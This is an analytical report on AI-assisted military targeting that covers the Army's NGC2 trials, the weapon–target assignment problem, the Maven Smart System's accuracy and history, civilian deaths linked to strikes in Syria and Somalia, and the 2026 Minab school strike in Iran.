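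In late July 2026 the division took the system to Project Convergence Capstone 6 at Fort Irwin, California. Nearly 9,000 soldiers took part in more than 2,000 fire missions, according to AFCEA's *Army Establishes the Way Forward With NGC2 Ecosystem* (2026), which reports Welch's account. It also reports times to target of "minutes to seconds" and connections that stayed strong under persistent attack.

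Reporters on the ground heard more mixed accounts. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026), based on four days at the exercise, reports that soldiers praised the live map of friendly positions and some of the AI applications, but described overheating equipment, fairly frequent connection problems and applications that lacked data they needed. Some cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that some soldiers kept whiteboard maps as a backup because they were still learning to use their tablets.

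Both accounts can be true, because a division's network may work well on average while individual units lose their connections and can't use it to call for artillery. The soldiers also fired blanks in the mock battle that Axios describes, so the event could test how quickly orders travel but provides much less evidence about whether the weapons would have hit the right targets.

The Army announced on 29 July that NGC2 was ready for wider use, while Ellis called it "functional but not optimized" in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). I Corps, a higher headquarters focused on the Pacific, will receive it next. GAO reports that the Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, but the Army has neither a detailed schedule nor an estimate of the total cost. Equipping the 4th Infantry Division alone cost more than $1 billion.

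### Choosing for all the targets at once

With two targets, an experienced officer can pick the weapons unaided. With hundreds, the best weapon for one target may be the only useful weapon against another, so the choices have to be made together. This is the weapon–target assignment problem. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, give its standard form, which is to choose the values of xᵢⱼ that

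minimise ∑ⱼ Vⱼ × ∏ᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^(xᵢⱼ)

Here i indexes the weapons and j the targets. Vⱼ is the value of target j, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that weapon i destroys target j if fired at it. The decision variable xᵢⱼ is 1 if weapon i goes to target j and 0 otherwise. Each weapon can go to only one target.

The factor (1 − pᵢⱼ) is the chance that target j survives weapon i. Raising it to the power 0 gives 1, so weapons sent elsewhere don't affect the result. Multiplying the factors for one target (∏) gives its chance of surviving everything fired at it. Multiplying this by Vⱼ and summing over all targets (∑) gives the total value expected to survive, which the attacker wants to minimise.

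Take two targets, worth 10 and 6, and two weapons. Weapon A destroys target 1 with probability 0.8 and target 2 with probability 0.7. For weapon B the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.1. There are four possible plans:

| Plan | Target 1: value left | Target 2: value left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to 1, B to 2 | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 | 7.4 |
| B to 1, A to 2 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 | 6.8 |
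| Both to 1 | 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1 | 6 | 7.0 |
| Both to 2 | 10 | 6 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 1.62 | 11.62 |

The second plan is the best, even though it assigns the better weapon to the less valuable target, because B is nearly useless against target 2 but has an even chance against target 1.

A program that always took the best remaining shot would not find this plan. It would first send A to target 1, because that shot removes 8 points of value, more than any other. B could then remove 1 more point from target 1 or 0.6 from target 2, so the program would send B to target 1 as well, leaving 7.0 points. Coffman told C4ISRNET that FIRESTORM paired targets with the best available shooter as soldiers and sensors identified them. It is unclear from that description whether FIRESTORM planned the pairings jointly or took the targets one at a time.

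The number of plans grows extremely fast. Ten weapons and ten targets allow 10 billion plans, and 200 of each allow about 10⁴⁶⁰. Standard methods could still find the best plan quickly if the weapons' contributions could be added together. But the contributions interact. Weapon B removes 5 points from target 1 if it fires alone, and only 1 if weapon A fires at it too.

Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved that the problem of matching weapons to targets is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014), which discusses this result, offers a method that comes as close to the best answer as the user likes in reasonable time, but only if the number of targets is fixed.

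Pytlak and colleagues report that solving a case with 200 weapons and 200 targets directly takes at least several tens of minutes, far too long for a launcher that moves after two minutes. Most published methods are therefore heuristics, which find a good plan quickly without guaranteeing the best one. One heuristic is to repeatedly take the best remaining shot, which in the example came within 0.2 of the best result. Other methods keep a population of plans and repeatedly combine and alter the better ones. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) proposes an algorithm that spreads the assignment over many agents with little communication between them, which would be useful under jamming.

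Exact methods have also become much faster. Newer ones assign whole packages of weapons to targets. There are far too many possible packages to list, so the program starts with a few and adds only those that could improve the plan. Pytlak and colleagues say this approach can now efficiently solve cases with more than 10,000 targets and weapons, if all the targets are known at the start. When new targets keep appearing, they plan several stages ahead, carry out the first stage and then plan again with the latest information.

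An assignment on the scale of a theatre is therefore no longer obviously beyond computers. The harder part is supplying the numbers.

### Where the numbers come from

The formula takes Vⱼ and pᵢⱼ as given. According to Pytlak and colleagues, air defence software estimates the threat before the assignment step by classifying each object and inferring its intent from its path, history and distance from whatever it might attack. The Patriot software misclassified the Tornado, a British aircraft, at this stage, and an assignment program using that classification would have selected the best available interceptor to shoot it down.

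Small changes in the numbers can also change the plan. If staff rate target 2 at 5 instead of 6, or keep the 6 but lower weapon A's chance against it from 0.7 to 0.6, the best plan is to fire both weapons at target 1 and leave target 2 alone. Few people could defend a 6 over a 5, or reliably tell a 70% chance from a 60% chance in the middle of a battle. An officer who sees only the winning plan can't tell how close the decision was. It would help to also show the second-best plan and the change in the numbers that would make it the best. Maven's ranking of strike options and the plans that newer software agents write raise the same problem.

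The multiplication also assumes that the weapons fail independently. If A misses target 1 only when the reported position is out of date, and B uses the same position, the second shot achieves nothing and the value left there stays at 2 instead of falling to 1.

In Pytlak and colleagues' version of the problem, every weapon must be assigned to a target. A theatre commander may want to save scarce missiles for the following week, or not attack at all. A modeller can add these options, but then somebody has to put a value on next week's targets as well.

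The most dangerous assumption is that everything on the list is a target. Suppose that a certain hit on a real launcher is worth 10 and a hit on a civilian object is worth −100. If the software is 90% sure that the object is a launcher, the expected value of the strike is

0.90 × 10 + 0.10 × (−100) = −1

At 95% it is

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = +4.5

The answer changes from "hold" to "fire" at about 91%. If somebody sets the civilian loss at −1,000 instead, it changes at about 99%. Whoever chooses that number in effect decides how high the software's confidence must be before it answers "fire". The confidence figure may also be wrong. A model trained for a week on wrecks in Colorado may report 95% confidence but be right far less often on vehicles under trees in another country.

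Waiting may be better even when the expected value of firing is positive. Suppose a drone could identify the object with certainty. At 95% confidence that the object is a launcher, firing at once is worth 4.5. Looking first and firing only at a real launcher is worth 9.5 if the launcher is still there afterwards. Waiting is therefore better unless the launcher has more than about a 53% chance of escaping. An army whose software saves several minutes of retyping and phone calls can use one of them to check with a drone, as operators did with some of Prometheus's detections in 2020.

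The law of armed conflict can't be reduced to a sum like this, however carefully people choose the numbers. If the value of the launcher is raised from 10 to 1,000 and the civilian loss stays at −100, an attack at only 10% confidence has an expected value of 0.10 × 1,000 − 0.90 × 100 = +10. A system following this calculation would recommend attacking something that is probably civilian. The duties of distinction and precaution prohibit that, however valuable the launcher would have been.

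## The Maven Smart System and the joining of a theatre's sensors

FIRESTORM could only choose weapons for targets that another program had already found. Across a theatre, finding targets is the bigger job, because the sensors belong to many owners and report in different formats. The US military's main software for this is the Maven Smart System (MSS), which puts the reports on one map, marks possible targets, and takes a chosen target through approval and assignment to a weapon. The Pentagon and Palantir, which builds MSS, have published a good deal about its speed but much less about its accuracy.

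### A programme, its models and a platform

The name Maven covers three things. Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that started in April 2017. Its recognition models find objects such as vehicles in images and video. The Maven Smart System (MSS) is the platform where people see those detections alongside other data and act on them. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, took over the imagery side in January 2023, according to its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. It calls its part NGA Maven. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the platform's licences. Officials sometimes mix up the names, and the U.S. Department of War has written of "NGA's Maven Smart System".

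Errors can come from the recognition model or from the platform. The model may label a bus as a launcher. A better model would not help if the platform shows a correctly labelled launcher where it stood an hour ago.

Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, draws the history from *Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Colonel Drew Cukor, a Marine officer at the Pentagon, wanted AI to go through the drone video that nobody had time to watch. A colleague paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified footage. The model could put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared, which was enough to win approval. By the end of 2017 the team had models running on drone footage in Somalia, but special operations troops there found them useless and disconnected them. The troops later found some use for them, as in one raid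 where an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. More than half of the detections were still wrong.

Google supplied some of the early algorithms and let its contract end in 2019, after its employees protested. The Maven team kept using the algorithms with another company's support until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work.

At first, units displayed the detections in whatever program they already used to watch drone video. In 2018 Cukor brought in Palantir and a few other organisations to build a dedicated display, and Palantir's prototype became MSS. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps first tried it for targeting at its North Carolina base in the summer of 2020. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), which relays a Bloomberg report, reports that a program scanned satellite images and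 proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed it, and the system messaged a rocket launcher, which destroyed the tank. It was the first time American soldiers had hit a target that an AI program had located and identified. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the overall test "did not go especially well".

In 2022 the corps began using Maven to help Ukraine. It passed on what it called "points of interest", a phrase chosen so that the United States would not appear to be fighting Russia directly. These often included a time, an elevation and a slightly imprecise position. Kraus reports 70 such targets on some days and a one-day record of 267. Ukrainian forces made the strikes, so American detections went through a second army before a weapon was fired.

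### From a data feed to a fire order

The 179 sources that fed MSS at US Central Command in 2024 supplied different kinds of data. CSIS lists drone video, several kinds of radar, intercepted signals and documents. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, the system can also take in location data from mobile phones and social media posts. Cukor told an interviewer that before such software, analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

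Putting all of this on one map requires a shared data model, which is an agreed list of the kinds of object, the properties each has and the ways they can be linked. Palantir calls its version an ontology. The launcher is a single record, to which the drone's image, the radar's firing point and an intercepted radio call are all attached, each with its own time and source. The record also links to nearby friendly units and to any request to strike. Without the model, the same three reports would produce three symbols that an analyst has to reconcile. The platform can also limit what each person sees according to their role and security clearance, as Probasco explains. This allowed NATO members to join one of the corps' exercises in 2023.

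Recognition models then search the images, and possible targets appear on the user's screen outlined in yellow. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and places that forces must not strike, such as schools and hospitals. A model can produce a yellow outline from today's image alone, but a school gets a blue outline only if someone has recorded that the building is a school.

People review the labels, but they can't review all of them. Vice Admiral Whitworth, who then directed NGA, mentioned "millions of detects" a day in a speech (*VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, 2025). If a person needed five seconds for each, reviewing even one million would take almost 1,400 hours, or full eight-hour shifts for about 174 people. Most detections must therefore go unexamined, and the order in which the software presents them largely determines which ones people check.

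DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* describes a public demonstration in March 2026 in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, showed the next steps. With three mouse clicks, the user turns an object on the map into a detection and moves it into a workflow, a digital queue where each item waits for the next decision. The software proposes ways to attack the object and ranks the available aircraft and weapons. How the ranking weighs distance, fuel and time to strike is not public, so an outsider can't tell what would move the second option into first place.

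The request goes up the chain of command for approval and then to the unit that will fire. C4ISRNET reported in 2024 that the 18th Airborne Corps could pass on a target in under a minute. In a later exercise, a rocket launcher crew received target data through MSS while training to load the launcher onto a transport aircraft and deploy it. After the strike, the user can watch the target through the same sensor feeds. If staff assess the battle damage, they can store their assessments in the system, which makes it easier to compare the software's label for the target with what the weapon hit.

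Stanley's main claim is that all this happens in one system, whereas people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine. Removing this work, which GAO described as "swivel chair" work, is a gain however well the recognition models perform, because people no longer risk mistyping coordinates as they copy them.

Managing a theatre's ISTAR also involves deciding where the sensors should look next, but public accounts of MSS contain much less about this. Stanley says the project began with the aim of using AI to "tip and cue" sensors, meaning that one sensor's detection prompts another to look. Whitworth describes analysts and collection staff working together around the clock to plan what satellites should photograph. He also reports that, in three tests of two other NGA tools, the time needed to create a request for satellite images fell from 60 minutes to five. Even with faster requests,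 somebody still has to refuse most of them when thirty units want the same satellite in the same quarter of an hour.

### What language models add

Recognition models perform narrow tasks, such as identifying whether a patch of pixels is a tank. Large language models can work with text and take instructions in ordinary language. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections, look for patterns over time, help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and draft courses of action. An analyst might ask which vehicles have visited a depot at night this month and get an answer without writing a database query.

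The evidence for these uses varies in quality. Manson told Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that, according to her own reporting, American forces used both computer vision and Anthropic's language model, Claude, in MSS during the war with Iran. The Pentagon has since fallen out with Anthropic. CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documents that describe separate tools for querying uploaded documents, building assistants, and creating new functions without writing code. Another feature uses a language model to search the rules on what the United States may show to which ally. These rules often delay intelligence sharing, so this feature may matter as much to a coalition as any targeting tool.

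The more ambitious uses are known mainly from Palantir's own demonstrations. In a 2023 video, an analyst asks an assistant about the battlefield, receives several courses of action and starts to carry one out from the same window. The scenario was fictional, and the functions were still only planned. In March 2026 the company published examples in which an assistant answered questions about another firm's detections and suggested next steps from drone data. These examples show that the parts connect, but not how often an assistant misses a relevant report or states something that no report contains.

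An anonymous NGA official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Together, the two would make targeting fifty times faster. But the official gave no baseline or method in the published accounts, and a model that summarises twenty reports in seconds saves time only if the reader does not then have to check them all. A former senior defence official called Stanley's demonstration an "extended Palantir commercial" and complained to DefenseScoop that viewers had wrongly concluded that AI was running the war.

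### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known result for MSS comes from Scarlet Dragon, the series of exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps developed the system. The exercises began in 2020 as a tabletop game in the basement of the corps' headquarters. Later ones progressed from simulations to live fire at practice targets. Developers changed the software in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises, and engineers sat beside the soldiers.

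Probasco reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Whitworth, CSIS, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, and Breaking Defense (2025) have all repeated the comparison, but they do not independently confirm it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco trace the result to an analysis by Probasco's own research centre and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Probasco's public brief deliberately leaves out the operational details. It calls the 2003 cell the most efficient in US history but does not define efficiency or give either cell's targets per hour or number of mistakes.

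The conditions also differed, since the 2003 cell was fighting a war and the 2020s cell was in an exercise with practice targets and much better satellites. Some of the labour had moved elsewhere, and the 20 do not include the people who labelled training images, the NGA staff who maintain the models or the employees of at least 21 companies that worked on the software. The saving might not carry over to air strikes either, since Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe planning air sorties as significantly more complex than the Army's process for artillery and missiles.

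Cukor's estimate of how analysts spent their time allows a rough check. If 97% of the work was gathering data and software removed every minute of it, the remaining 3% would still occupy

2,000 × 0.03 = 60 people

That is three times as many as the corps used. His percentages were an offhand remark and did not describe the 2003 cell, so the comparison is weak evidence by itself, but it suggests that joining up the data can't easily explain the whole saving. The rest would have to come from software doing some of the analysis, people spending less time on each target, or work that the count left out. Only the first is clearly an improvement, and only if the software does the analysis well.

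Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour to strike or dismiss a target. In a cell of 20, each person would have to make 50 decisions an hour, which leaves 72 seconds for each decision, or 36 seconds per person if two people have to look at every target. That might be ample for dismissing a wrecked truck in a desert, but it is very little for working out who is in a house. The time need not be divided equally. A cell could dismiss 900 obvious mistakes in two seconds each and spend over ten minutes on each of the other 100, but only if the software and the commander both allow targets to wait in the queue.

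One officer told Manson of agreeing with the algorithm in "a rapid staccato: 'Accept. Accept. Accept.'" But Probasco found that soldiers switched algorithms off when they noticed the accuracy falling. Both can happen in the same unit. Somebody who clicks "accept" for an hour may be relying on a good model or may have stopped checking its output, and the log of clicks would be the same either way.

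### How often the recognition is right

Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for analysts of the 18th Airborne Corps. Its training images came mostly from deserts, and it did worse elsewhere. The first generation of models had been far weaker, with accuracy under 30% in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times under 10%, according to Manson's figures in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises an article in The Intercept. In Ukraine the models struggled with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book. Training one algorithm could take 10,000 labelled images, and the project narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

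The comparison of 60% with 84% seems to favour the analysts, but they can look at only a small part of the imagery. Suppose that 100 enemy vehicles are spread evenly through one day's images, that analysts have time for 5% of those images, and that the two percentages describe how many vehicles each side finds:

- Analysts working alone find 5 × 0.84, or about 4 vehicles.
- If the software searches everything and analysts check what it flags, they end up with 100 × 0.60 × 0.84, or about 50.
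- If both could search everything separately, they would miss 100 × 0.40 × 0.16, or about 6, and find 94.

The second arrangement is far better than the first, even though the software is worse than a person at analysing any single image. But it leaves half of the vehicles off the map, and nobody looking at the map would know which ones are missing. The calculation assumes that analysts recognise the flagged vehicles as often as any others and that their mistakes are unrelated to the software's.

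The 60% figure also doesn't measure how many harmless vehicles the software marks as targets. If the same images contain 10,000 civilian vehicles and the model mislabels 1% of them, it will produce 100 false targets alongside the 60 real ones. False targets can outnumber real ones in this way when an army searches a city, because a city contains many more lorries than launchers. The same arithmetic applies to the Patriot alarms in Iraq.

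The 2024 figures are old for this field, and the models have very probably improved since. The official numbers that followed mostly measure speed and volume instead. In May 2025 Whitworth called distinguishing combatants from non-combatants the most vital thing in targeting, but the measure of progress he gave was how quickly the models run, which had improved by 80% in a year. He also announced that NGA had accredited its first two models under a new scheme for checking reliability, including one used in NGA Maven, but he gave no scores. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says* reports that analysts sorted through 40% more imagery in a year with the software's help. CSIS writes that MSS can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but supports this with the comparison of staff numbers, which doesn't measure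 rigor or judgment.

### The car at Barisha

The best-documented case of a Maven detection that may have killed civilians occurred one night in October 2019, when US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that most American sensors were watching the compound when Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. A better recognition score would not have helped in this case.

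The vehicle carried a farm labourer named Barakat and two friends, who were driving him home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim that they were civilians harmed in the raid. After the American broadcaster NPR investigated, the military opened a second review but never released the results.

The software had correctly identified a vehicle, which was its only task. Whether the vehicle was a threat depended on who was in it and where it was going, which a label could not show. The commander had little time and had troops on the ground to protect. Under those conditions, people can easily mistake a new object near a terrorist leader's house in the middle of a raid for an approaching enemy. A sensor system that finds more objects gives people more to interpret, but no extra time to do so if it finds them in the last minute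 of an operation.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Shabibi also compared civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven's arrival there in December 2017. Airwars collects local reports of strikes and civilian deaths and grades how well the evidence supports them. Bot Mutiny gives the main figures for the two years on each side of that date:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
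| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The number of deaths more than tripled, but so did much else change. The simplest cause is the number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed

25 ÷ 64 × 153 ≈ 60 people

So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths are associated with the larger number of strikes, and about 19 with more deaths per strike. The rise in the share of harmful strikes, from roughly 9 of 64 to roughly 32 of 153, is also uncertain. If the underlying risk had stayed the same and each strike were independent, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about one time in four.

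The rules for strikes had also changed. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. According to The Intercept (2020), this removed the requirement to be nearly certain that a strike would not hurt civilians. The Nation's *Death From Above* reports that forces could now attack anyone they judged to be a member of the armed group Al Shabab, even if that person did not threaten the United States. It also reports that fewer agencies had to vet each attack. Any of these changes could raise both the number of strikes and the harm from each.

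The timing makes it even harder to attribute the whole rise to the software. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* found that the annual rate of strikes had tripled since April 2017, eight months before the models arrived. Those eight months fall in Shabibi's "before" period. The special operations troops in Somalia also disconnected the models at first, so the models probably went almost unused for part of the "after" period.

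The civilian death counts are disputed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* reports that US Africa Command maintained in 2019 that more than 100 strikes since 2017 had killed no civilians. The military has since confirmed five civilian deaths in the whole campaign. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates between 91 and 167 from incidents with fair or confirmed evidence since 2007. Shabibi's two minimums total 104 for only four years, more than Airwars' minimum of 91 since 2007, so the new study must count some incidents that the earlier estimate left out or include later additions to the records.

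Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence for the more accurate targeting and reduced harm that the software's advocates have promised, and this conclusion is well supported. He does not claim that Maven caused the deaths. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders can't compare strikes that used the models with similar ones that didn't. A Maven team member once argued that the ten Afghan civilians whom a US drone killed in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if the project had reached drone cameras sooner. He or she may be right, since the strike did not use Maven. But a Maven detection led to the attack at Barisha, and anyone who counts the hypothetical rescue in Kabul as evidence must count that attack too. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology is critical to protecting civilians, a claim that the Pentagon's records could test.

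The models could plausibly increase harm even if each detection is accurate. If finding targets had been the bottleneck, finding more of them leads to more strikes, and if the risk per strike stays the same, more civilians die. An army could offset this by using some of the time it saves to check targets more carefully, but in Somalia the rules changed to require less checking.

### A hundred thousand users and an audit

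MSS grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun, according to a Pentagon official's figures reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Every US combatant command uses MSS, and NATO has bought a version. The earlier figure of 20,000, from May 2025, may describe a different group, because Whitworth was counting people who reached NGA Maven through more than 35 separate tools.

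The Pentagon signed a five-year contract for MSS worth up to $480 million in May 2024, and a year later raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make MSS a programme of record by the end of September. That status gives it a lasting place in the budget and, according to Feinberg's memo, rigorous testing standards and clear accountability. The 2027 budget request includes a combined $2.3 billion for MSS and the Joint Fires Network, a related battle-management system.

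The memo presents MSS as central to CJADC2, the effort to connect sensors and weapons across services and allies. GAO's April 2025 audit of that effort had found problems beyond separate systems and excessive classification. According to CSIS's summary, the Pentagon had no framework to guide CJADC2 and no concrete goals for tracking progress, and people in one part of the department knew little of what others had learned from experiments.

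MSS solves some of these problems. When all the commands use one platform, they don't each have to build a separate map, and one connection to a new sensor can serve them all. Stanley told a conference in September that MSS had already replaced "six, eight, ten" systems, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. The Pentagon is now adding data on supplies, readiness and budgets. The war with Iran showed that commanders lacked a 90-day outlook for their munitions, which they need to decide which missiles to hold back.

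But buying a common platform doesn't change who owns the data or who may see it. It also means that a security flaw in MSS would affect every theatre, and a former official warned DefenseScoop that software put together in such a hurry probably has such flaws. The system also needs computers that can handle secret data, and the Pentagon doesn't have enough of them. Officials want government-owned data centres and computers in containers that could travel with the forces.

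GAO's complaint about goals is the hardest to answer with the published numbers. The user count shows that the software is popular, but not how old a target's position was when the weapon was fired, how many launchers the models missed, or in what share of strikes anyone checked what had been hit. MSS could record most of this in normal use, because detection, approval and damage assessment all pass through it.

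## The war with Iran and the strike on the Minab school

The war with Iran was the first in which American commanders used AI on a large scale to select targets, and the Maven Smart System (MSS) was their main tool. The United States and Israel began bombing on 28 February 2026, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. On the first morning, an American missile hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, and officials have given journalists conflicting accounts of whether AI contributed to the mistake.

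### What the software did

Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, including more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air-defence targets. According to the commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), MSS supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. This figure doesn't show how many targets the software chose, because "supported" could mean that the software proposed the target or only that it displayed the target on a map.

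The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, based on interviews with more than a dozen people, reports that MSS suggested targets, supplied precise coordinates and ranked them by importance while planners prepared the campaign. MSS also helped evaluate strikes afterwards. Klare adds that commanders could ask for lists of a particular kind of target, such as radar stations, and get new lists within minutes of receiving damage reports.

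Accounts differ on what Anthropic's language model, Claude, did inside MSS. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, which carries a New York Times report, says Claude does not directly create targets but works with MSS to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Both may loosely describe the same process. If Claude summarises documents about a known site and MSS then moves that site up the list, officials might disagree about whether Claude suggested a target.

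Many of the targets had also been identified long before the software existed. The United States had been planning for a possible war with Iran for decades. Israeli intelligence supplied many locations, and planners added hundreds more in the final weeks before the war. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said on 11 March that AI tools cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

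### One target every 86 seconds

The pace of the first day invites a simple calculation:

24 × 60 × 60 seconds / 1,000 targets ≈ 86 seconds per target

It is tempting to conclude that someone had 86 seconds to review each target. But a car factory can finish a car every minute even though each car takes a day to build, because many people work on many cars at once. Suppose that 20 reviewers are on duty at all times and share the targets between them:

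20 × 24 × 60 = 28,800 person-minutes

28,800 / 1,000 ≈ 29 person-minutes per target

That takes about 60 people working eight-hour shifts. If two people must review every target, each person has about 14 minutes per target. If there are only 20 people, each working one shift, and one person reviews each target, the time falls to under 10 minutes. Central Command has not said how many reviewers it had.

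The work could also have begun before the war. Staffing the same 20 posts for the two weeks beforehand would have allowed nearly seven hours for each of the 1,000 targets. According to the Washington Post, the Israeli military said that the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites.

The rate of strikes doesn't prove that reviewers had too little time, least of all to check a building that had stood in the same place for years. The rate matters more for targets that appear during the war and for old ones that need rechecking. By 11 March the Americans had hit 5,500 targets and were bringing in more analysts to vet new ones. Three people familiar with the process told the Washington Post that older targets may not have had up-to-date vetting.

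### How a school stayed on the target list

The building that became the Shajareh Tayyebeh school once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Washington Post used satellite images to date the wall between the school and the base to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. A play area appears on Google Earth by 2017. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, adds that the site no longer had watchtowers, and that it now had blue and pink walls and a marked-out sports pitch. Some pupils were children of Guard officers, and others came from local families.

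In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times report, says the tool was not connected to the official target database and the note never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the official database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in data. Each location has its own number and an agency responsible for keeping its information current. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that the agency responsible for the Minab site was probably either the DIA or Central Command's own intelligence staff. The same person thought the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the analysts.

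The Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), which would automate much of the updating, should already have replaced MIDB but is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never had a link to the official one. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

A working link would have shown two contradictory descriptions of the same building, a naval facility and a school. Software could not have determined which was correct from the descriptions alone, but the contradiction would have given someone a reason to look at a recent image. Nobody had that reason while only one description was visible.

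According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the military relied on seven-year-old images. Images from about 2019 would have been taken after the wall was built and the play area appeared. If the date is right, the images already showed both, so their age alone does not explain the strike. In that case, either nobody looked for these features or nobody connected them with the entry in MIDB.

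Target vetting should have provided another chance to catch the error, but US doctrine makes it optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Central Command did review its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it asked for formal vetting.

Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports for CNN that the databases explicitly warned users that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Senior commanders went ahead anyway, and two of CNN's sources said they did so for "expediency", to have enough targets at the start of the war. If this is accurate, better labelling of old data would not have been enough, because the commanders already knew some of it was old.

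### The staff who maintained the no-strike lists

Planners also check targets against no-strike lists of protected places. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon created at the direction of Congress in late 2022, helped keep the lists current. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the center's staff sharply. Wes Bryant, who had led its work on assessing civilian harm, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped updates to the lists (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*).

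The original mistake predated the cuts. MIDB had been wrong for about a decade, the unread note dated from 2019, and Bryant says that people at the Pentagon already knew the no-strike list was out of date when he worked there. The cuts removed a group of people whose job was to correct the list. It is impossible to know whether they would have checked Minab in time, since the list covered protected sites in many countries.

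The Intercept (2026) reports that the Pentagon's watchdog examined the wider programme and found that the department may not be complying with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have. Officials at the Joint Staff and the regional commands told the watchdog that the loss of funding and staff also increased the risk to American personnel and to the success of their missions.

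### The morning of 28 February

Teachers heard that bombs had begun to fall on Tehran at about 9.40 and started phoning parents to collect their children. State media announced at 10.15 that all schools were closing. Amnesty International (2026) reports that the provincial governor said the strike came at 10.45, but a father waiting outside told the Washington Post that he did not arrive until about 11.20.

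Munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound. Eight experts who reviewed a video for the Washington Post identified a Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile, striking a building near the school. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. The Associated Press could not establish how many missiles hit the school itself.

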